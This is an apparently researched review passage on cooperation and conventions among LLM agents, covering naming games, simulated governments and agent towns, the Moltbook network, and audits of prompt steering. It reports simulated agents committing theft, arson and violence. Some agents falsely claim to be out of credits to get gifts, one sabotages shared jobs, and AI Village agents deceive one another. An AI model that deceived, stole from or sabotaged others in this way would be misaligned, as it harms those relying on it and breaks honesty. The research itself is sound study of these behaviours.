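|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | 80 agents |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 agents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 agents, the largest size tested |

A group larger than its limit can stay divided almost indefinitely. In one simulation, De Marzo and colleagues started with a group of 150 Llama 3 agents and split any group that failed to agree, until the remaining groups were small enough to agree. The limit tends to rise with a model's score on a general knowledge test. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is less certain, since the researchers ran its group of 1,000 only once.

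*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests a fairly mundane reason for the limits. The models followed a three-to-one majority in lists of every length, but became less responsive to narrow majorities as the lists grew. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the totals, this decline disappeared. GPT-4o could also tell which option was more common when asked directly, so it seems able to count the list but doesn't reliably do so when asked only for its own choice. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline. (The study puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents instead of 80, partly because it looks for the point where a group stops leaning either way, not where full agreement becomes unlikely.)

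De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain (about 150). The comparison is weak because reading a list of letters is much easier than maintaining that many relationships.

The result is also less clearly emergent than the naming game's, because the prompt shows each agent the state of the whole group, and a lone agent given the same list already tends to follow the majority. The group's contribution is to turn a small, accidental lead into full agreement.

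### Were the models repeating what they had read?

Researchers have studied the naming game for decades, and some of that work is probably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that Flint Ashery and colleagues can't tell whether their agents formed a convention or reproduced results from the training text (data leakage), because the agents would end up agreeing in either case.

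Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the description of the game, ten times each, and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would settle on one choice.

They also object that the simulation's code includes a rule from the traditional naming game, under which an agent that matches keeps only the matched name. If the code makes a name more likely to be used again, that name's success is partly built in.

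Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the rule is a standard part of the game and can explain only how a pair agrees. If pairs agree on different letters, some agents still have to switch before the whole group can agree. In their data, a match also didn't fix an agent's choice, since Llama 3.1 agents usually abandoned a successful letter after one failure.

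Their reply to the leakage objection rests on the same difference between pairs and groups. They asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. This is weak evidence on its own, because the prompt plainly describes two players. But the models, assuming one opponent, recommended keeping the first successful choice for the rest of the game. If the agents had all done that, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed.

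The reversals are harder to explain as recall. A model acting out a story about conventions should keep a convention once the group has one, yet committed minorities overturned established conventions, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q unprompted. It is also hard to see how the published literature could have taught Llama 3.1 to favour M over Q.

Both sides are partly right. The habit of repeating what works and changing what doesn't could easily come from training text, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. But agents with this habit don't need to know how the experiment ends to reach agreement. In the traditional naming game, programs with no training text reach agreement by following simple rules. So the group's agreement can be emergent even if the habits that produce it are learned. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge a human parallel, since economics students are more likely than others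 to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

Several tests could narrow the disagreement:

- **An unfamiliar game:** Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing one that the models can't have read about. The difficulty is making it new while keeping it relevant to human behaviour.
- **Controlled training data:** researchers could train one model with the literature on conventions and another without it, then compare their groups.
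- **Prediction from single agents:** researchers could record how one agent responds to every possible history and use those responses to simulate a group. If the simulation matched the real group, there would be no need to suppose that the agents knew how the game was meant to end.

Leakage is a more serious problem for games with a famous result. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In informal tests in 2024, most models cited existing research as the basis for their choices.

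### A sovereign and a tax

The political philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the 17th century that people without a government would live in constant conflict and would give up their freedom to an all-powerful ruler in return for safety. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues built a world to see whether agents would do the same.

In a simulation by Dai and colleagues, nine agents each start with two units of food and one of land. Every day an agent can farm, trade, donate or rob someone. The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger agent is more likely to win, with a 73% chance if it is one point stronger. The agents began by robbing one another, but gradually conceded to stronger agents and traded more peacefully. They eventually lived under a single dominant agent, which the researchers interpret as Hobbes's sovereign.

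Dai and colleagues built much of this outcome into the simulation. They made food and land scarce, gave the agents different strengths and levels of aggression, and included conceding as one of the few possible responses to robbery. The prompt also gave every agent a desire for peace and stability, and the researchers' design describes how frequent losers might concede in return for protection. The agents themselves worked out from experience whom to rob and whom to obey. The models' training data also very probably included text about Hobbes, so the leakage objection is stronger here than in the naming game.

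Project Sid, a 2024 project by the company Altera, put much larger groups of agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took on different jobs, such as farming and mining, without being assigned them. The researchers, however, wrote the first constitution, which included a tax, and set up a procedure for amending it. They also added influential agents that argued for or against taxation. The other agents mostly followed the rules and voted to change them, which shows that they could work within an institution they had not invented.

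### Leaders and kings

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds elections to a shared-resource game based on GovSim. Four candidates, whose personas range from altruistic to competitive, each propose a policy. The other agents vote, and the winner's policy is added to everyone's prompt. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. The agents most often elected candidates whose personas favoured maximising the group's reward.

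The researchers designed the office, the candidates' values and the voting system, while the agents wrote the policies and chose between them. The leader can't force anyone to harvest less, so compliance is voluntary. Part of the benefit may come from having a policy before the first harvest, since groups in the original GovSim couldn't talk until after it.

In SovSim, the environment from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents share a pool of money without voting on how to use it. The pool starts at $120 and doubles after each round, up to that maximum. In the ordinary game, the agents all choose at once and can take up to $30 each. A boss has the same $30 limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last but can take everything left.

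| Model | No ruler | Boss | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds. Clever self-interest on the king's part does not fully explain the collapses, because a king can earn more over two rounds by leaving money in the pool than by emptying it in the first. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. If the three subjects each take $15 from a full pool, $75 remains. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. A king that takes $15 earns 20 points, 5 from the money it takes and 15 from the $60 left, and can do so again next round because the pool refills.

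Even a selfish king should therefore wait until the end, and GPT-4o's king did roughly that. In a run that survived, it took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. Kings that emptied the pool early may have been greedy, but they got less than they could have by waiting. The experiment shows how agents use power that the designers gave them, but it can't show whether a group would have created a king.

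### Agents that write their own laws

The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) have the most freedom. In its environment, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery and can each propose one law per round, written as a short computer program. The software tests each law and shows the agents a preview of its effects before they vote. If a majority approves, the program enforces the law in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move money or expel a member.

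The study covered eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs for each model and condition. When fish were plentiful, the group survived without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% of runs with them. This is encouraging but uncertain, because the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.211).

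Under the harshest conditions, lawmaking hardly helped. The lake shrinks until the group can safely catch only 28 units of fish a round. Each agent needs seven, so the lake can feed four agents but not five. Unless the group has built up savings, someone has to leave or starve. Without laws, no group avoided starvation, and with laws only 2.5% did.

The agents did think of expelling members, but they rarely agreed to it:

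| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion, with no victim shown in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

To check whether the preview caused the difference, the researcher took one law from an earlier run and varied only the timing of the expulsion. Agents approved it 8% of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, and 55% when it applied only in a future crisis. Their support also depended on who would be expelled. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named someone else, but only 3% when it named the proposer.

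When one agent could pass laws alone, every expulsion law passed, but only 15% of groups avoided starvation. The share was 27.5% with extended reasoning, and the same with 100 units already in a common treasury. All the successful groups with extended reasoning had reduced their membership. With a treasury, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members by sharing out the reserve.

The agents in this study wrote laws, including some that restricted their own catches, but the designers supplied majority voting, automatic enforcement and the list of things a law could change. Enforcement is usually the hard part of an institution, because someone has to watch for offenders and punish them. Here the software did both without any effort from the agents.

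### Why the evidence for conventions is stronger

In the naming game, the prompt doesn't mention a group, and the designers didn't choose the winning letter. They gave two agents a reason to match, and agreement across the population followed. The result held across four models, different group sizes and different wordings of the prompt. There is some doubt about where the agents' habits came from, but much less that interaction turned them into a shared convention.

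None of the institutional studies supports an equally strong claim. Their agents chose whom to obey, elected leaders and wrote laws, but the designers had already built most of the mechanisms that gave those choices effect. The agents usually rejected laws that would place a serious and obvious burden on a particular member.

These experiments gave agents little opportunity to invent an institution, so they don't show that agents can't. A better test would give a group a shared resource and let them talk, watch one another and spend their own resources on punishment, but would not provide votes, offices or automatic enforcement. If the agents then set up a system of guards and kept contributing resources to it, without their prompts mentioning one, the institution would be much more clearly their own.

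## What happens in long-running agent worlds and on live agent platforms?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few dozen rounds and gave agents a short list of actions. Researchers have also begun to run agents for weeks in worlds with far more to do, and to study agents that people have connected to live websites. Short experiments miss behaviour that appears only after days of interaction, but researchers usually have less control over the causes of behaviour in longer projects.

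### Five towns, fifteen days

The best-known of these worlds comes from the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a virtual town that each started with ten agents and ran for 15 days. Within each of four towns, all the agents ran on the same model. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

Each town has more than 40 locations, and its agents have over 120 tools for actions such as sending a message, publishing a blog post, punching a neighbour and setting fire to a building. Many tools work only in particular locations. Agents keep a log of events, a diary and notes on their relationships, and they receive real news and New York's weather.

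An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, the town's currency, and each agent starts with three. To earn more, agents present their achievements every few days and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal up to ten at a time. Proposals that win 70% approval can change the constitution, or add or remove an agent.

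| Town | Model | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT | GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| Mixed | All four | 3 | 352 or 237 |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's blog post, *Emergence World*. The paper lists 237 crimes for the mixed town instead of 352, and neither source explains the difference. Emergence AI ran each town "several" times and reports the same broad outcome each time, but it doesn't give the number of runs. All of its figures come from one run per town.

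These were inexpensive models, not the companies' best, and the version of Grok had no extended reasoning. Akkil and colleagues say that the results are not a ranking of the models, but news coverage ranked them anyway. For example, the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) called Claude the safest.

The company says only that the GPT agents starved because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026) gives a popular but doubtful explanation, that they all discussed plans for cooperating and none of them earned anything. The agents published just 12 public posts and cast no votes on proposals, so if they did spend their time discussing plans, they did it in private conversations.

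### What the designers wrote into the towns

The rules forbade violence, but the prompt also presented it as useful. Every agent had a need for influence, and one way to replenish it was to "assert social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)". In the next sentence, the prompt described physical violence as criminal. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

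The roles pushed agents towards conflict too. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", had instructions to manufacture productive conflict, including through physical confrontation. Flora, the "resource strategist", had instructions to propose taxes and penalties, and her role description stated that the economy should punish inaction. On the first day in the Claude town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax", and the town adopted it. The law came largely from the role Flora was given, although the other agents could have voted it down.

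These roles and rules can't explain why the five towns turned out so differently, because every town had them. The model is the obvious explanation, but the prompts also differed in one small way, since each named the model that powered the agent. A Grok agent may have acted partly on what it learned about Grok in training. Leaving out that line would be an easy way to check this.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports another explanation for the crimes, the researchers' view that the models had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This doesn't fit the Grok town, where the agents started fighting within hours and five had committed violations by the end of the first day.

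The newsletter aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, called the experiment a genuine advance but cautioned that its incentives were engineered, it had only ten agents, chance affected the results, and nobody independent had audited them. The small number of agents is a bigger limitation than it may seem, because agents in a town react to one another and so are not separate tests of a model. For comparing models, the 683 crimes in one town count as a single observation.

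### Lying and giving in the town without crime

The Claude town's record of zero crimes counts only punches, thefts and arson. Akkil and colleagues also used a language model to look for lies in the agents' messages and diaries, then checked the flagged claims against town records. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases of an agent telling others it was out of credits when it wasn't, usually to ask for a gift. They found seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town.

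This is a form of free-riding, since these agents were taking advantage of their neighbours' generosity. But the counts don't show that Claude agents were the least honest. A lie told to five neighbours counts five times, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that all 29 messages flagged in the Claude town came from about six episodes. (The other 11 belonged to two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the town would respond.)

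None of the 29 flagged messages appeared in the first nine days, so a one-week test would have found no deception. The single run can't show why they appeared on the tenth day. The agents' behaviour may have drifted as their memories accumulated, or something in the town may have changed.

Agents in the Claude town were peaceful but do not appear to have been especially generous. The average agent there transferred 0.81 credits a day to others, compared with 1.40 in the Gemini town and 4.44 in the mixed town, the other two surviving towns. Some of these transfers may have been payments rather than gifts.

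### Do agents pick up one another's habits?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the other agents around it, and call the resulting change in conduct *normative drift*. They compared how often each model broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
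| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

The three Grok agents committed ten violations in the mixed town. At the rate in the all-Grok town, they would have committed about 105. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, but the mix of roles also differed. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town, including conflict mediator, whereas in the mixed town they were a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist.

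The blog post makes a stronger claim about Claude, that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three acts by one Claude agent, Kade, who threatened an agent called Flora once and stole from her twice on the tenth day. Flora, who ran on Gemini in this town, had already burned down both the library and Kade's home twice. The other Claude agent committed no violations. Kade's acts look like retaliation against an offender, or what Axelrod called vengefulness, and aren't good evidence that Kade had adopted Flora's norms.

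Agents running on the same model also behaved very differently. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while the third, Anchor, committed three. Mira later cast the deciding vote for her own removal from the town. Emergence AI calls this a milestone, but it happened once, in a world where the designers had made removal by vote possible.

The mixed town's crime count rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. The blog post points to a simpler explanation: seven of the ten agents had died.

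Akkil also told the magazine Shaastra that both kindness and crime spread among agents (*How AI agents' societies evolve*, 2026). He said that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour. This might be contagion, but two agents at the same party may both hug people because of the party. Researchers could test for contagion by making one agent hug a randomly chosen neighbour and watching whether the neighbour then hugs others.

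The same approach would help test the effect of mixing models. Researchers could rotate the models through the roles, repeat each arrangement many times, and replace a single agent while keeping the rest of the town unchanged. If Grok agents were still calmer among Claude agents than among other Grok agents, their neighbours would be the likely cause.

### Cooperation when thinking costs energy

*The Energy Society* gives up the detail of a town in return for more control. Five agents, each running on a different small open-weight model, live for up to 30 days. Every token they write costs energy, and an agent shuts down when it runs out. The cost of one call to a model is

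C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 units and a model of size 9 about 45.

Each day, the agents recommend actions to one another, and then each chooses to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solve the same one split the reward. Only a donation can revive an agent that has shut down.

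The researchers changed one sentence in the prompt, so that each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative version. They ran each version five times with the same sets of jobs.

| Model | Days active, competitive | Days active, cooperative | Share of actions that were donations, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
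| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated in the competitive version. In the cooperative one, the smaller agents repeatedly revived the two larger ones, and some ran out of energy as a result. This is cooperation in the strict sense, because the donors gave up something they needed. It was mostly engineered, because it depended on a sentence instructing the agents to care about the total, but they worked out for themselves that reviving others might serve that goal.

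Donating probably didn't serve the goal very well. The five agents were active for a combined 112 days on average in the cooperative version, compared with 109 in the competitive one. Qwen3.5-9B, which received the most donations, earned only about 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so the donors were keeping alive an agent that used up most of what they gave it.

Further experiments changed one feature at a time. When larger models no longer lost more energy per token, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, so the agents used donations to rescue others rather than to share wealth. Without the daily recommendations, agents chose the same job as one another about 21 times per run, up from 13 in the competitive version and 9 in the cooperative one. Without memory, they attempted many more hard jobs, apparently because they had no record of failing them.

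Agents could also spend 10 units to spoil a job for everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times, all in the competitive version. Sabotage used up the agent's action for the day, so the agent lost a chance to earn. Each version had five runs, and results differed widely between them, so only the larger effects are reliable. Still, the design makes it much easier to tell what caused those effects than in Emergence AI's towns.

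### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent. It works much like Reddit, with communities, comments and votes. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments by more than 120,000 agents over 40 days.

Agents on Moltbook commented quickly but rarely had back-and-forth exchanges. A typical post received its first comment within 55 seconds, yet 91.4% of the agents that posted never returned to their own threads. On Reddit, people who start a thread take part in the discussion roughly 30–40% of the time. In 85.6% of Moltbook's conversations, no reply received a reply. Almost two-thirds of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they answered, and there was almost no open disagreement.

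Agents on Moltbook showed few signs of lasting relationships. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. The 22% figure comes from a study of who follows whom on Twitter, which isn't quite the same as interaction, but Reddit's range of 30–60% is also far higher. Agents didn't form groups around shared interests either, since 97.9% never posted in a community that matched their profile.

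The data probably exaggerate some of these gaps. Moltbook's interface doesn't provide every comment in a deep thread, so the researchers missed some replies to replies, which several of these measures count. They collected 7,243 of the busiest posts again in full to reduce the problem. The missing replies are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

Zerhoudi and colleagues recount that other studies of Moltbook reached more favourable conclusions. For example, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that more than 150,000 agents had formed communities around themes such as philosophy, travel and AI consciousness without human guidance. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. Both findings may be true, because agents can create a travel community and then post about anything in it.

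Manik and Wang (2026) found that toxic replies were rare even though about 18% of 39,026 posts urged others to act. They took this as a sign that the agents regulate one another, but agents that almost never disagree will produce few hostile replies even without norms against hostility.

### Instructions, memory and owners

Agents usually reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on a person's own computer. By default, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes, and the agent works through it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that these agents have no memory between sessions, no real goals and no reward for taking part. Without a record of past conversations, an agent has no reason to resume them and can't knowingly return a favour.

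The checklist explains much of what the agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to Moltbook's instructions. Strict limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, changed behaviour at once. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. After a redesign in early March, daily posts fell by half. No comparison group kept the old instructions, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. A sudden burst of activity on Moltbook may therefore be a response to changed instructions rather than a social trend.

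Each agent has a human owner, who has to set it up and verify it by email and with a post on X. Owners can also give their agents instructions that other users can't see, so a strange or impressive post may not be the agent's own idea.

Unlike Moltbook's agents, those in the AI Village, a project that the non-profit AI Digest started in 2025, have a memory and shared goals. Each agent adds a summary of every session to a file that serves as its memory. The shared goals, such as setting up online shops, last one to three weeks. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports that the Village has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day.

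The Village's agents are mostly cooperative, according to Shaastra, though researchers have seen them deceive one another. When a GPT agent struggled with a video game the group had built, a DeepSeek agent put itself in charge and demanded a status update every 30 seconds. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site, not a controlled experiment. The Village is also much smaller than Moltbook and gives its agents joint projects, so memory is only one possible reason they keep working together.

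## How much of the cooperation comes from prompts, design and training?

Moltbook's agents began to upvote good posts once upvoting became a step in their checklist. Critics suspect that much of the cooperation in controlled experiments has a similar explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers see a group of agents cooperate and conclude that the cooperation emerged from the agents' interaction.
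2. This conclusion holds only if the cooperation didn't come from somewhere else.
3. It could have come from the instructions, from the procedure and information that the designers supplied, from training that makes models helpful, or from the model's knowledge of a famous experiment.
4. Few studies rule out all of these sources.
5. Most claims of emergent cooperation are therefore unproven.

An unproven claim may still be true, so the next step is to test for each source.

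| Possible source | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | CAMEL's prompt gives both agents a common interest | Remove or reverse the sentence and run the experiment again |
| Procedure and supplied information | GovSim's hint contains the safe catch | Change what agents know, or when they act, and keep everything else the same |
| Training | Isabella accepts almost every suggestion for her party | Run the same experiment on the model before and after instruction tuning |
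| Recognition | A model has read about the Prisoner's Dilemma | Ask the model what the prompt is testing, then disguise the experiment and see whether behaviour changes |

The sources of cooperation can overlap. If a game labels an option "Cooperate", the word may both suggest how to behave and help the model identify the game.

### An audit of 576 studies

The largest check of this kind is *The PIMMUR Principles*, in its version of September 2026. Its researchers searched four databases and found 350 papers, from December 2022 to May 2026, that together report 576 studies. They checked each study against six principles, whose initials make up the name:

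- **Profile:** agents differ from one another, for example in background, personality or role.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to what other agents say or do, and not to a summary that the researcher wrote.
- **Memory:** agents keep and update what they have learned from one round to the next.
- **Minimal-Control:** the prompt contains what agents need in order to take part, without pushing them towards the expected behaviour.
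- **Unawareness:** agents can't work out what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare their results with data about people, and not only with a theoretical model.

The table shows the percentage of studies that met each principle, leaving out those that didn't report enough to judge.

| Principle | Cooperation and trust (29 studies) | Public goods and shared resources (28) | Collaboration and division of labour (22) | Open-ended agent societies (10) | All studies (576) |
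|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 75.9 | 80.0 | 90.9 | 100 | 85.4 |
| Interaction | 96.6 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 100 | 92.6 |
| Memory | 92.3 | 95.5 | 94.4 | 100 | 83.5 |
| Minimal-Control | 54.2 | 57.9 | 27.8 | 37.5 | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | 29.2 | 10.5 | 61.1 | 87.5 | 37.7 |
| Realism | 36.0 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 0 | 36.1 |

91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. Most met the first three, partly because the criteria were lenient. For example, a study met the Profile principle if its agents had even one distinguishing attribute, such as an occupation.

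To test whether models recognise the experiments, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to identify the experiment and predict its outcome. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. They recognised studies of shared resources about 91% of the time but open-ended societies only 25% of the time, presumably because a fishery with a collapsing stock resembles a textbook example much more closely than a town does.

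The same six models also judged whether each prompt contained anything that could steer agents towards the behaviour under study. They flagged 50.6% of the prompts. Open-ended societies and collaboration studies did worse on this test than studies of shared resources, so the two problems tend to affect different kinds of research. Researchers who borrow a classic game need few instructions, but the models know the game. Those who build a new world avoid this but often write the desired behaviour into it. (The figures for open-ended societies apparently rest on only eight studies with usable prompts.)

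Only two of the criteria behind the 91.1% figure, Minimal-Control and Unawareness, bear directly on whether a behaviour was imported, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten studies reported false cooperation. A study that never compares its agents with people fails Realism, even if the agents did learn to cooperate with one another. The researchers exempt studies that ask only what a group of machines does, and much of the work on cooperation is of this kind.

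### Five experiments run again

The researchers then repeated five of the experiments, first with the original design and then with one that followed the principles.

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed the news at the end | 32.8% believed it |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation | 60.7% of groups ended up balanced | 34.4% ended up balanced |
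| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to be accurate | The message changed slowly | It changed faster |
| Following the crowd | Replaced a stated majority with a discussion | Agents often switched to the majority's answer | They switched less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Replaced friend counts with conversation | A few agents had many friends | The same pattern |

The fake-news study is the clearest case of goal injection. Its prompt included the statement that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and an instruction to "demonstrate a similar tendency". The study then reported confirmation bias in the agents. Without that instruction, the GPT-3.5 agents often asked for independent verification. When a story contradicted elementary science, nearly all the groups rejected it within five rounds.

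The study of friends and enemies tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that groups of three tend towards patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original version, each agent read a list of who liked whom and answered whether its own opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. Some agents, running on Llama 3 70B, mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the revised version, the agents had different personalities, talked to one another and described their relationships in their own words.

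The researchers also introduced these changes step by step. Real conversation alone made almost no difference. The share of balanced groups was 14 percentage points lower in the version with varied personalities and 26 points lower in the version that hid the purpose of the experiment. This is good evidence that agents can behave differently when they recognise an experiment.

In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The amount of distortion did not differ significantly between agents given no instruction about accuracy and those told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079), which is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike. In the crowd experiment, which used GPT-4o-mini and 2,152 questions, the odds of switching differed by a factor of 1.54 between the two designs.

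### What the audit leaves open

None of the five experiments is about cooperation. The closest is the one on friends and enemies, where removing the cue in the revised design eliminated the textbook pattern and made agents friendlier. An agent whose two friends disliked each other usually commented on the problem and stayed friends with both, which looks like ordinary agreeableness.

The researchers also chose the five studies because each broke either Minimal-Control or Unawareness, had released its code and claimed to resemble human behaviour. The reruns therefore can't show how often the other 571 studies would change. Even for this selected group, the paper's summary that the effects "often vanish or reverse" is too strong. A third of the agents still believed the fake news. The friendship network kept its shape when agents chose friends by talking to them, and it no longer needed the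 name shuffling the original study had relied on, which strengthens that finding.

Some of the revisions changed several things at once. In the original friends-and-enemies study, the agents gave one of two labels, while in the revised one, software classified their descriptions as positive or negative. Part of the 26-point drop could therefore come from the change in scoring.

The two tests that used models as judges also have weaknesses. For 33 of the simulations, the researchers compared the models' verdicts on steering with a human verdict. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.49, and the models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. GPT-5.6-Terra flagged 72% of all the prompts, while Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27%. Models often flagged personality traits that the human judges considered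 a normal part of a persona.

The recognition test used models from 2026, but many of the agents in the original studies ran on much older ones. GPT-3.5 may not have recognised an experiment that GPT-5.6-Terra does. In a smaller pilot, models such as GPT-4o recognised 50.8% of the experiments, and the researchers conclude that recognition increases as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the different selection of papers.

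Also, a model that can name an experiment when asked may not recognise it while taking part. The best check would be to use a model whose training data couldn't have included the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests models such as Talkie-13B, which was trained only on historical text. If such a model behaved the same way, recognition couldn't be the reason, but these models are small and might fail at the game for other reasons.

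### Does the word "Cooperate" make agents cooperate?

A more direct approach is to keep the game and change its wording. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) does this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two copies of a model play 50 rounds. Each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The table shows how often the first player cooperated when it had to answer without reasoning first.

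| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presented as a neutral task, without the name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". The game's name and exact payoffs made little difference. When the options were shapes instead, cooperation fell to about half or less, although the incentives hadn't changed. In six other social dilemmas with randomly generated payoffs and neutral labels, the same three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

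Llama-3-8B did the opposite, almost always defecting in the named game and cooperating much more when the name was removed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it had recognised the game and wasn't calculating from the payoffs. Because textbooks present defection as the rational choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, recognition can reduce cooperation as well as increase it, which critics overlook when they treat recognition only as a source of false cooperation.

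The larger models also cooperated less when they had to reason step by step before choosing. Llama-3-70B defected almost every time, and the two Qwen models usually did.

How much this counts against the agents depends on how people would respond to the same change. *Exploit or conform?* (2026), a study of how models use beliefs about their community, notes that wording affects people too, largely by changing what they expect others to do. A person might reasonably take the word "Cooperate" as a sign that the other player will be friendly. The study used the labels "action 1" and "action 2" but says that even these aren't entirely neutral.

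Background stories have a similar effect. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that three models cooperated about 31 percentage points more often when a game was about sharing with friends than when it was about business. The researchers based this estimate on published rates that they reconstructed and deliberately adjusted downwards, and they still need to confirm it with direct experiments.

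Some prompts state the expected behaviour in numbers. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how social norms emerge, the standard prompt gives each agent a numerical tendency to cooperate. The study also tests a version without that number, a minimal version that doesn't describe the agent's internal state, and one with more neutral verbs. The effect of the broader changes varied by model, which suggests that researchers should repeat such tests for each model they use.

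### When one model knows everyone's secrets

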